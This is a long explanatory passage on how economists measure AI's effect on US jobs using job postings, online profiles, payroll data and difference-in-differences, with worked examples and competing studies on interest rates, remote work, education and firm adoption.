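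The official measure of job openings in the United States is JOLTS. *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) compares it with postings collected by Revelio Labs, a company that gathers both advertisements and profiles. Both counts had fallen by about 30% since January 2022, but Revelio's was much higher. JOLTS counts jobs that are open on the last business day of the month and that the employer intends to fill within 30 days, whereas Revelio counts every advertisement that was online at any time in the month. If an insurer fills one post on September 20 and is still advertising another that starts in January, Revelio counts two for September and JOLTS counts none.

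The similar trends suggest that postings track total job openings, but they provide little evidence about postings for clerks or programmers, because JOLTS does not record occupations. Scaling postings to match JOLTS in each industry would have the same limitation.

### When AI writes the advertisement

Generative AI may also change how many advertisements employers post for each person they hire. Wiles and Horton, in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), report an experiment on a large online labour market that offered a random selection of would-be employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they made no more matches with workers. The extra advertisements came from people less intent on hiring, and advertisements in the AI group were more generic and less informative.

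If AI drafts raise postings by 19% without changing hiring, there are 19% more postings per hire. If employers also cut hiring in an exposed occupation by 15%, postings would still rise by about 1% (0.85 × 1.19), and postings data would not show the fall in hiring. The distortion is probably smaller at large companies, which advertise regularly and have old postings to copy, than among the first-time employers in the experiment.

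### Changed tasks under the same job title

Job postings have a big advantage over job counts because they describe the work. If AI changes a claims clerk's tasks, the employer's next advertisement might show the change within months, long before O\*NET does.

Wang, Wei and Wang looked for such changes in Lightcast's advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. The 188 million advertisements were too many to analyse individually, so they drew a random 5% from each combination of occupation, industry and seniority, or about 9.4 million. They used one language model to list three to ten tasks for each advertisement and a second to assess whether current AI tools could at least halve the time each task takes, the test that Eloundou and co-authors applied to O\*NET. Tasks linked to specialised skills counted double. Each advertisement got its own score from 0 to 1, so two advertisements for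 clerks could have different scores, and the average for clerks could change over time.

The average score rose to 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered. It can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because they describe the same jobs differently. The researchers separated the two by sorting advertisements into groups and splitting the change in the average since 2021 into three terms, each added up over all the groups:

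change in average = Σ (change in share × old score) + Σ (old share × change in score) + Σ (change in share × change in score)

Suppose there are only two groups, clerks and drivers:

| | Share of postings, 2021 | Share of postings, later | Score, 2021 | Score, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Drivers | 50% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average falls from 0.35 to 0.26. The shift from clerks to drivers lowers it by 0.05, and the change in clerks' tasks lowers it by another 0.05. The interaction between the two raises it by 0.01, because the tasks changed in a group that had shrunk.

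From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, shifts between groups accounted for 52% of the movement in the real data, changed tasks within groups for 39.5% and the interaction for 8.5%. These percentages are calculated without plus and minus signs (in the example they would be 45%, 45% and 9%), so they are not strictly shares of the fall. Shifts between groups accounted for 71% of the movement among senior jobs and 60% among junior ones, but the software found clear signs of seniority in only 13% of advertisements and classed the rest as intermediate.

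A count of jobs by occupation would miss the within-group change. This change remained after a check that removed shifts between industries, which matters because finance and technology are both exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates. However, the overall change is small. The average score fell by about 4%, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. Employers can also rewrite an advertisement without changing the job. Since AI drafts make advertisements more generic, some of the apparent redesign may come from employers using AI to write them. The study does not compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, and Wang and colleagues do not treat the timing as proof of cause. Postings in exposed occupations had begun to fall before ChatGPT's release.

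### Postings at companies exposed to AI agents

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) compares companies instead of occupations to study AI agents, which carry out work in several steps by calling on other software. Few companies disclose how much they use agents, so the paper infers each company's exposure from its share price.

They started with OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, and measured weekly growth in the text processed when a model ended its response by calling a software tool. They then estimated how closely each company's shares had moved with that growth over the previous 26 weeks, after allowing for the stock market as a whole. They linked 1,784 listed companies to 34.8 million Lightcast job advertisements, about 18% of the American total from January 2022 to July 2026.

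Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months. Another analysis compared postings before and after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a tool for running AI agents, on September 29, 2025. Before the release, the trend in postings did not differ significantly between more and less exposed companies. Over the following six months, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 4.7% lower growth, or about 90 fewer postings at an average company that would otherwise have posted about 2,000. Comparing postings for the same occupation at different companies reduced the figure to 3.3%, so most of the slowdown was not due to the occupations companies recruit for.

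The researchers used the text of the advertisements to separate junior from senior jobs. The table shows estimates that also control for a company's exposure to AI in general.

| Type of posting | Difference in six-month growth per standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| Senior jobs | −0.4% (not significant) |
| All other jobs | −4.5% |
| Six or more years' experience required | +1.5% (not significant) |
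| Up to five years' experience required | −4.9% |

This fits the fall in hiring of young workers that other researchers found in payroll and tax records, but it is based on job advertisements. Nine months after the release, the most exposed quarter of companies posted about 1% fewer advertisements than before, while the least exposed quarter posted about 7% more, so the difference comes mostly from growth at the less exposed companies.

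The measure of exposure is also indirect. It reflects what investors believed, and a share price can move with the use of AI agents for reasons unrelated to a company's staff. Borri and colleagues checked the measure against companies' reports to regulators and found a modest link. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. The design also assumes that the federal government shutdown, which began two days after Claude Code 2.0 came out, did not affect more and less exposed companies differently.

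### What online profiles can and cannot show

A profile on a site such as LinkedIn lists a person's current and past employers, so researchers can track both hires and departures. Revelio Labs uses about 104 million profiles, covering roughly 65% of the American workforce. It deletes fake accounts, merges duplicates, and uses job titles, descriptions and career histories to assign occupations. It leaves out freelancers, the self-employed, interns and anyone at a company with fewer than five profiles.

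Online profiles over-represent white-collar staff, large firms and cities, so Revelio weights them to match the official occupation survey. If it expects to find only a quarter of the nurses in Vermont, it counts each one it finds as four, which also multiplies any error in a profile by four. The occupation survey is slow to show a sudden loss of jobs in one occupation, so the weighted profiles could be slow to show it too.

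Profiles are often out of date because people tend to update them late, especially after losing a job, and the companies that collect them revisit each one only occasionally. Lightcast adds advertisements every day but profiles only once a quarter. Revelio compares old snapshots of each company with later ones to learn how many job moves usually appear late, then adds its estimate of the moves still missing. This works if people keep updating their profiles with the same delay. If dismissed workers started taking longer to find new jobs and left their old ones on their profiles in the meantime, Revelio would probably count too many of them as employed.

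Revelio's monthly job gains have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 with those in the payroll survey. Its hiring rate and the JOLTS rate have both fallen by about 30% since January 2022, but Revelio's kept weakening through 2025, while the JOLTS rate had largely levelled off in mid-2024. Both could be right, because Revelio's data mostly reflect permanent professional jobs, while JOLTS also includes seasonal and temporary ones.

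Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, combined job postings with online profiles. The latest version of their study follows 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as adopting generative AI if it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build the technology into its operations. The ADP study has no comparable sign of which individual firms use AI.

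From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at these firms fell sharply compared with other firms, according to an abstract published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). The researchers also compared junior with senior staff and found that the relative fall in junior jobs came mainly from slower hiring, not more departures.

The method will miss many firms that use AI. An insurer that buys a finished claims system doesn't need to advertise for an integrator, so it is placed in the comparison group. If it then hires fewer juniors because of the system, the measured gap between the groups shrinks. The method could also overstate the gap, because firms that recruit integrators may have been reorganising, or cutting back after the pandemic boom, for other reasons. The effect also appears surprisingly early, since few firms can have rebuilt their work around ChatGPT within four months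 of its release. The spread of remote work could also explain weaker junior hiring.

Profiles are also a weak guide to seniority, because they give a job title but not a grade. An "analyst" may be a new graduate at a bank or someone with 20 years' experience in a government department. The finding about hiring is also less secure than it looks. People who find a job have a reason to add it to their profile, but Revelio notes that moves into unemployment or caregiving are less likely to show up. If a firm dismisses a junior clerk and she leaves her old job on her profile, neither her departure nor the fall in employment appears in the data. Profile data are therefore better at detecting jobs that firms did not fill than jobs they cut.

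## Separating AI from other causes

Payrolls, tax records, job postings and online profiles all show weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI since about 2022. But the same period included the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades, the end of a pandemic hiring boom and a lasting shift to remote work. To try to isolate AI's effect, economists compare either occupations that are more and less exposed to AI or firms that have and have not adopted it.

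### Four numbers and an assumption

The comparison of occupations is usually a difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form needs four numbers:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Suppose clerks are exposed to AI and care aides are not.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young clerks | 50,000 | 46,000 | −8% |
| Young care aides | 40,000 | 42,000 | +5% |

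The estimated effect is −8 − 5, or −13 percentage points. If the number of clerks had grown by 5%, as the number of care aides did, there would be 52,500 clerks, which is 6,500 more than there are. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the groups, such as pay, and anything that affects both equally, such as a general slowdown.

The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without it. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If higher interest rates alone would have held clerks' growth to 1%, then 4 of the 13 points are not due to AI. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it is about what would have happened without AI. Researchers instead check whether the two groups grew at similar rates in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but it could still be wrong.

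With hundreds of occupations and many months, researchers put the same comparison into a regression:

employment(i, t) = α(i) + δ(t) + β × exposure(i) × after(t) + ε(i, t)

α(i) is a constant for each occupation, δ(t) is a constant for each month, after(t) is 1 once the technology has arrived and 0 before, and ε is noise. The coefficient β is the effect, and with two groups and two dates it equals −13, as before. To allow for another cause, such as remote work, researchers add a second term of the same kind. β then comes from comparing occupations that are alike in remote work but differ in exposure to AI.

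### When the decline began

The regression needs a start date for the "after" period, and most studies use ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) finds that job postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Iscenko and Curto Millet both work for Google, which sells AI, but they used 238 million Lightcast postings and the same exposure scores as the ADP study of young workers. They also doubt that firms could have reacted to ChatGPT so fast. Almost half of the fall in the number of young software developers and customer service workers in ADP's records had happened by June 2023, but companies could not build ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and a version with security guarantees for businesses came out that August.

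A hiring slowdown at every age can look like an effect specific to young workers. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at each age from 22 to 65, which hires nobody and dismisses nobody for a year. By the end it has no 22-year-olds, so the 22–25 group has shrunk by a quarter. The older groups are the same size as before, because younger colleagues have aged into them.

Exposed jobs tend to recruit at 22 or later because more of them require a degree, so a general hiring freeze would hit their 22- to 25-year-olds hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar divergence between more and less exposed jobs among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. The difference in recruitment is smaller in both groups.

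In occupations exposed to AI, such as computing and office work, the chance of being on unemployment benefits also began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and levelled off afterwards. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimated this chance by dividing the number of unemployment insurance claimants by employment in each of 22 broad occupation groups, by state and month, from January 2015 to October 2025. New graduates often can't claim, so the study also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. They were also under-represented in better-paid jobs, which suggests a weak market for graduates in general.

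The ADP researchers accept that trends diverged early. Their longer panel, which starts in 2018, compares employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The most exposed fifth gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office work held up better than most work during the pandemic. It has since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss returned the gap to its 2018–19 level by about November 2022, and the other 17 took it below that level.

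If the fall were only the end of a boom, it should have stopped in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years. However, the gap had already moved 13 points in one direction and 13 in the other before firms had ChatGPT. Parallel trends did not hold in those years, and other causes might also explain a further 17 points.

In February 2026, the ADP researchers conceded part of the timing argument in a note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). After they allowed for changes that affect all of a firm's workers, the relative fall in employment among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other factors. There is therefore less disagreement about 2022 and 2023 than the competing headlines suggest, and the later years matter more.

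### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as postings for jobs exposed to AI peaked. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

Frank and colleagues tested whether interest rates could explain the change in their unemployment series. When they dated the change to November 2022 and ignored interest rates, they found that exposure to AI had a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT's launch. That effect was no longer significant when they let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure. The first result is therefore fragile, but the test does not establish that rates were the cause. The federal funds rate is a single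 national series that was high for most of the months after the launch and never above 2.5% from 2015 to 2021, so the model has little variation with which to separate the effect of rates from that of AI.

The ADP researchers instead used a score for how strongly each occupation's employment had responded to past changes in interest rates. They compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, first without controls and then holding other occupational characteristics constant. The table gives the results for 22- to 25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

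| Held constant | Gap in employment growth (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to their results. They use a score for how sensitive each occupation is to rates, and the most sensitive, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. But other economists estimated the score from rate changes before 2020, and it mostly reflects how rates affect industries that make goods. It also ignores workers' age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture well how the 2022 increases affected office work, which is the effect in dispute.

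The better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening while rates stabilised and then fell. The end of the technology hiring boom can't explain most of the gap either, since excluding computer occupations barely changed the estimate and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. These results also count against a tax change that Frank and colleagues raise as a possible cause, which from 2022 made American firms spread the deduction for software developers' pay over five years.

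### Remote work

New recruits who work from home are harder to supervise and may learn more slowly, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced people. Remote work also spread through largely the same occupations as AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranked 683 occupations on both and found a correlation of 0.77 between the rankings. It measured remote work by the share of an occupation's job advertisements in 2021–22 that offered at least one day a week at home.

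They then used 243 million new hires from Revelio Labs' profiles and 407 million Lightcast job postings, covering the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The main outcome was the share of new hires who were junior. Without remote work in the regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in that share after 2022. With remote work included, the fall was 0.41 points. The coefficient on remote work changed less, from −1.69 on its own to −1.42 with AI exposure included.

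The arithmetic of leaving out a cause explains why the AI estimate shrank:

AI coefficient alone = AI coefficient with remote work included + r × remote-work coefficient

The published coefficients imply that remote-work exposure rises by about 0.66, on average, when AI exposure rises by one standard deviation. Multiplying 0.66 by the remote-work coefficient of −1.42 and adding the AI coefficient of −0.41 gives −1.35, which matches the simple regression's −1.34 within rounding. If the model is right, about 0.94 of the 1.34 points that the simple regression attributes to AI are due to remote work.

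A regression can also attribute one cause's effect to another if the first is measured badly. Lambert and Schindler simulated a world in which only AI mattered and added as much random noise to the AI score as there was signal. The regression wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in 4.8% of the simulations. But some errors in exposure scores are not random, because the scores miss what newer models can do. The remote-work measure also reflects what employers actually offered, while the AI score reflects only what the technology could do. When Lambert and Schindler swapped in other measures, remote work still had the larger coefficient in 21 of 24 variations.

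Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same remote-work data, and their estimate shrank only from −17.9 to −15.2. Among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, they found that young people's employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They conclude that the two studies' results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and identify juniors mainly by job title and career history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and identify them by age.

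The two studies also have different main outcomes. If a bank halves its hiring at every level, the junior share of its hires stays the same, but its number of young employees falls. Cuts like this could account for some of the decline in ADP's headline comparison, but they would not show up in Lambert and Schindler's measure.

Remote work and AI may be linked, rather than competing, explanations for changes in employment. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that machines could more easily take over. Some evidence suggests that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work did make it easier for firms to adopt AI, holding remote work constant would remove part of AI's effect.

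### Education

Of the controls, education changes the ADP estimate most. Holding constant the share of workers with a degree roughly halves it, to −9.1 points. The interval around that figure includes both zero and the original −17.9, so education could explain all of the gap or none of it.

The effect of AI is hard to separate from that of education because occupations more exposed to AI also tend to need more graduates. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. A control for education therefore relies on the few kinds of job that don't follow this pattern.

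Whether the smaller figure, −9.1, is the better estimate depends on why education matters. Pandemic school closures may have left graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. In either case, the control should remove the difference, and the smaller figure is better. But generative AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If employers want fewer graduates for that reason, the control removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. The ADP researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. Frank and colleagues think the drop fits a generally weak market for graduates.

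Splitting occupations by the share of workers with degrees doesn't settle whether AI or a shock to graduates reduced young people's employment. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose in the least exposed, which a shock to graduates would not explain. Where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made little difference.

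AI could account for most of the fall since 2022 or very little of it. Rising interest rates fit the start of the decline much better than its continuation. Remote work and disrupted schooling, like AI, could have lasting effects. One piece of evidence for AI's role is that the decline is steepest in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude instead of working through them with it, which none of the other explanations obviously predicts. More months of the same data won't remove the overlap between jobs exposed to AI, remote jobs and graduate jobs. Frank and colleagues think that separating these explanations requires records linking workers to the AI their firms actually use.

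### Following the firms that adopt AI

Denmark comes closest to having such records. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked representative surveys of AI adoption to administrative records of workers' pay and hours. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that the effects on earnings and hours were precisely estimated at zero, and that workplaces adopting AI neither created nor destroyed jobs at a different rate. Humlum and Vestergaard found falling employment among young Danes, but their difference-in-differences analysis showed that AI was not the cause.

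That precise zero is stronger evidence than an American null result from a small sample, because it rules out all but small effects. It covered about two years after ChatGPT's release. In a second wave, nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, and there was still no measurable effect on earnings, according to Frank and colleagues. Users and non-users were paid differently, but that difference existed before ChatGPT. A researcher without the earlier records might have attributed it to chatbots.

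Giving staff a chatbot is a modest change, though, and American survey data suggest that deeper changes matter more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2% of firms in the Census Bureau's AI supplement said AI had reduced their employment. Reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions or had invested more in changing their operations to use it. The paper found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks after controlling for both factors. But the survey describes firms at one time and relies on managers' accounts of AI's effect, so it can't show whether the firms that cut jobs were already shrinking.

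Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, identified AI adoption from payments instead of survey answers. They matched spending through Ramp, where two of them work, to Revelio Labs' monthly headcounts for 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. The median growth rate had been 6.0% a year among the 5,633 adopters and 1.6% among the other firms, and 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, against 9.5% of the others. The researchers therefore compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would.

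The study also splits adopters by how much they spent per employee in the first three months. The 3,969 light spenders averaged $2.78 a month, and their headcount did not change significantly. The 1,664 heavy spenders averaged $33.67, and their headcount was 10.2% higher over the two years after adoption than that of similar firms yet to adopt. Entry-level headcount rose by 12.0%.

Heavy spenders averaged 27 employees, so 10% is about three people. Their estimated gain reached 32% after 18 months, which looks more like the growth of successful start-ups than the result of spending $34 a month per employee on software. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and recruit staff in the same quarter without one causing the other. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heavy spenders' headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's, whereas chance alone would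 usually produce one such month or none.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment *fell* at adopters. They identified adopters from job advertisements, and these firms were probably larger than Ramp's heavy spenders. Both studies used Revelio's profiles to measure employment, so the opposite results must come from which firms each study includes, how it defines adoption, or which firms it uses for comparison.

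### What linked records cannot fix

Firms that adopt AI are often already growing, reorganising or cutting costs, so even a complete register of AI use would not be enough to separate AI's effect on employment from the effects of those changes. Comparing early with late adopters helps only if the timing of adoption is unrelated to a firm's prospects.

Firms may also change their staffing before they adopt AI. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), American executives expected AI to lower headcounts by 1.2% over three years. Suppose an insurer with 100 clerks decides in 2025 to buy an AI system and stops replacing clerks who leave. It has 90 clerks when it installs the system in 2027 and 85 a year later. A study that measures from 2027 records a loss of 5 jobs instead of 15. If a study uses the same firm as a "not yet adopted" comparison in 2026, the firm's shrinking staff makes early adopters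 look as if they are gaining jobs. It is uncertain how common this is. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

Adoption data miss free tools and staff who use AI unofficially. If AI lowers employment by 5% at firms that use it, and 30% of the firms recorded as non-adopters also use it, employment among the recorded non-adopters falls by 1.5% on average. Comparing the two groups then gives an effect of 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.

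The hardest problem is that one firm's AI can change employment at another. Suppose two insurers each have 100 clerks. One adopts AI, wins customers with cheaper policies and ends up with 104 clerks. The other does not adopt AI, loses those customers and ends up with 90. Even with perfect records, comparing the two firms would suggest that AI raised employment growth by 14 percentage points, although together they lost six jobs.

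Comparing occupations partly avoids this, because clerks at both insurers count as exposed and their total falls by 3%. But it again mixes the effect of AI with those of interest rates, remote work and education. Economists who studied imports from China could compare whole local labour markets, where a struggling factory's rivals and suppliers were often in the same area. That would be harder with AI because, according to Brookings, many highly exposed occupations, such as office and clerical work, are not especially concentrated in particular places.

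## Methods for combining official and private data

Economists often combine official and private data because private data are quick but incomplete, while official data are slower or less detailed. The simplest methods use official totals to correct a private sample. More ambitious methods average several estimates of the same number or check one conclusion against sources with different weaknesses.

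### Reweighting a private sample

Reweighting corrects a sample that has too many workers of one kind and too few of another. Researchers sort the sample and the population into the same cells, such as industries, and give each cell a weight:

weight = number of workers in the population ÷ number of workers in the sample

Suppose employment of young office workers in exposed jobs has fallen 23% behind that of their less exposed peers, and there is no such gap outside offices. If office workers are 60% of a payroll company's sample, the average gap is 0.6 × 23%, or 13.8%. If they are only 35% of the national workforce, reweighting the sample to match reduces the gap to 0.35 × 23%, or about 8%. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it gives more weight to non-office workers, the smaller group in the sample. In this example, 10,000 reweighted records would be about as informative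 as 7,900 from a sample that already had the national mix.

In *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, the Federal Reserve economists Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022) sorted ADP's clients by industry and size and used the job counts in QCEW to weight each cell. They calculated growth only from businesses present in two consecutive weeks, so a new client did not count as new jobs. The weighted series had a very similar long-run growth rate to the official payroll survey, although nothing in the calculation forced it to, while the unweighted series had a markedly different one.

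But a weight multiplies every job in a cell by the same number, so it can't correct for differences between the sampled and unsampled firms within the cell. Suppose four-fifths of young office workers are at established firms, where their number fell by 10%, and the rest are at start-ups, where it rose by 15%. The true change is −5%, but an estimate from a sample with no start-ups would be −10%, whatever weight the office cell received. Separate cells for young and old firms would help only if the sample included some start-ups and recorded firms' ages, and ADP's records don't include firms' ages.

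Differences within cells probably also explain why adjusting for the mix of sectors did little to reconcile ADP's figures for young workers with the American Community Survey (ACS).

### Benchmarking a private series

Cajner and his co-authors also corrected the level of their ADP series once a year, much as BLS does with the payroll survey. They set each March's figure to the QCEW count and phased in the correction evenly over the preceding twelve months. If the series is 120,000 jobs too high in March, they subtract 10,000 from the previous April, 20,000 from May and so on, reaching the full 120,000 in March. Growth over the year matches the QCEW, but differences in growth from month to month still come from ADP.

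The size of these corrections shows how accurate the series was before them. From 2008 to 2017, the ADP series was closer than the payroll survey to the tax records in four years out of ten. Its typical error was 0.49% of employment, against 0.36% for the survey. However, it was more accurate than the survey around the 2007–09 recession, with an average error of about 200,000 jobs a year from 2008 to 2010, compared with 490,000. In real time, the payroll survey showed a loss of about 750,000 jobs by August 2008 and the ADP series a loss of about one million, while the final figure was 1.4 million. From 2013 to 2017, the ADP series overestimated job growth every year.

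Benchmarking is much less useful for research on AI. QCEW has no data on occupation or age, so it can correct the total for an industry but not the split between young clerks and older actuaries. A researcher could benchmark to the occupation survey instead, but the private series would then have that survey's three-year delay.

### Two noisy readings of one number

Benchmarking requires a more accurate count to adjust the data to, and no such count exists for a single month. Cajner and colleagues therefore treated the payroll survey and the ADP series as two noisy measures of the true monthly change in private jobs. Their model assumes that the true change tends to persist from one month to the next, and that each measure equals the true change plus a random error. They then estimated the true change from both series using a statistical procedure called the Kalman filter.

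A simpler version of the calculation uses only the current month. If the two errors are independent, the best average weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance:

combined estimate = (A ÷ a² + B ÷ b²) ÷ (1 ÷ a² + 1 ÷ b²)

A weighted average can combine the payroll survey and ADP readings, with each weight inversely proportional to the reading's standard error. The estimated standard errors were about 63,000 jobs for the payroll survey and 65,000 for ADP, which gives weights of 0.51 and 0.49. If the survey shows a gain of 100,000 jobs and ADP a gain of 40,000, the combined estimate is 0.51 × 100,000 + 0.49 × 40,000, or 70,600.

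The standard error of this average is about 45,000, 30% less than for either reading alone. The full model also uses the months before and after, which lowers the error to about 34,000, roughly half the 65,000 that BLS estimates for the payroll survey's private-sector figure.

ADP's private records can be trusted about as much as the official payroll survey because the two samples were about the same size and consisted mostly of different firms, so their sampling errors were similar in size and mostly independent. When the researchers used the household survey instead of ADP, the household survey received a weight of only 4%. By the formula above, that implies an error about five times the payroll survey's.

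Adding the ADP series to a forecast that already used financial markets' expectations improved it modestly, reducing the typical error in predicting the final payroll figure from 84,000 to 80,000 jobs. The series was more useful for its speed. In *Payroll Employment at the Weekly Frequency* (2023), the same team described weekly indexes that tracked employment during the pandemic.

Anyone using the method now would have to estimate the errors again, because the published weights rest on data from 2006 to 2018. Since then, far fewer employers have answered the payroll survey. BLS also re-estimates its model of business openings and closures every quarter, according to *Comments on the payroll data* (Decker, 2025). The Federal Reserve no longer receives ADP's weekly figures.

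A more basic limit is that the formula accounts for random error but not bias. For example, averaging the ADP and ACS results for young workers would give a figure that described neither ADP's clients nor the country.

### Adding occupations to official job openings

Online advertisements can supply the occupations that JOLTS lacks. Meisenbacher and colleagues turned the National Labor Exchange's advertisements into monthly counts of active jobs by occupation, industry and state from 2015 to 2025. Researchers can merge counts like these with JOLTS by assuming that an occupation's share of an industry's openings equals its share of the advertisements:

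openings for an occupation = sum over industries of (official openings × the occupation's share of advertisements)

If JOLTS counts 300,000 openings in finance and insurance, and 5% of the industry's job advertisements are for claims clerks, the estimate is 15,000 openings for claims clerks. Duplicate advertisements do not bias the estimate if they are equally common in every occupation, because the method uses only each occupation's share of advertisements.

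The estimate goes wrong when employers advertise a larger share of openings online in some occupations than in others. Suppose an industry has 50 openings for actuaries and 50 for clerks, and employers advertise 80% of the actuarial jobs online but only 40% of the clerical ones. That produces 40 advertisements for actuaries and 20 for clerks, so the method estimates that 67 of the 100 openings are for actuaries and 33 are for clerks.

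This matters less for trends if advertising habits stay the same. But if employers start filling more clerical jobs through referrals and advertise only 30% of them, estimated openings for clerks fall 18%, from 33 to 27, although the true number hasn't changed. Checking against JOLTS would not reveal the mistake, since the industry total is still right.

### Borrowing strength for small occupations

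Statisticians can also improve a noisy estimate for one occupation by using data on similar ones. They move the estimate part of the way towards the group's average, which is called shrinkage:

estimate = k × the occupation's own change + (1 − k) × the group's average change

k = t² ÷ (t² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the occupation's own figure, and t is how much true changes typically differ between occupations in the group. A noisier figure makes k smaller, so the estimate depends more on the group.

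An occupation with 200 respondents in the household survey has a standard error of about 10 percentage points for the change between two separate months. Suppose its measured employment fell by 20%, similar occupations fell by 4% on average, and true changes usually differ from that average by about 5 points. The weight on the occupation's own measured change, k, is then 5² ÷ (5² + 10²), or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × −20% + 0.8 × −4%, or −7.2%. Its standard error is about 4.5 points instead of 10.

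Shrinkage can, however, hide an effect confined to one occupation. If AI had removed a fifth of the jobs in this occupation and hardly any in the others, shrinkage would still give an estimate of about −7% on average. The method suits a technology that affects a whole family of occupations in much the same way. Setting k to zero merges the occupations completely, which works only if researchers choose the right ones to merge.

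### Coders, source by source

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board merged ten occupations to test whether employment of people who write code slowed after ChatGPT's release. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of the American workforce but accounted for more than a third of conversations with Claude in early data. Crane and Soto reason that if AI affects employment anywhere, the effect should appear among coders first.

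One study used O\*NET's rating of how important programming is to each occupation, on a scale from 1 to 5, to decide who counts as a coder. Computer programmers score 4.75. The cut-off is 2.76, just high enough to exclude computing managers, who score 2.75. The ten occupations above it employed 3.7% of workers in 2022.

Software developers were hard to rate because O\*NET gives them no programming rating. They make up more than a third of the group, while programmers make up only about 8%. A model based on O\*NET's task list rated developers 2.28, below the cut-off, because the list mostly describes planning and design. Crane and Soto then used workers' descriptions of their own duties from a Census Bureau survey. A second model classed 28% of developers' descriptions as programming, compared with 73% of programmers'. That still put developers near the top of all occupations, even though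 the model deliberately did not count phrases such as "develop software" as coding, which many of them had used. Crane and Soto therefore set the developers' rating to 4.

Monthly employment came from the household survey, in which total employment grew by 0.3% between March 2023 and March 2024, compared with 1.2% in the payroll survey. To avoid mistaking this difference for a slowdown among coders, Crane and Soto multiplied coders' share of employment in the household survey by the payroll survey's total. On this measure, the number of coders grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards.

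That slowdown could have come from the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with other employment in each industry:

expected growth = sum over industries of (share of coders in the industry × growth of its other employment)

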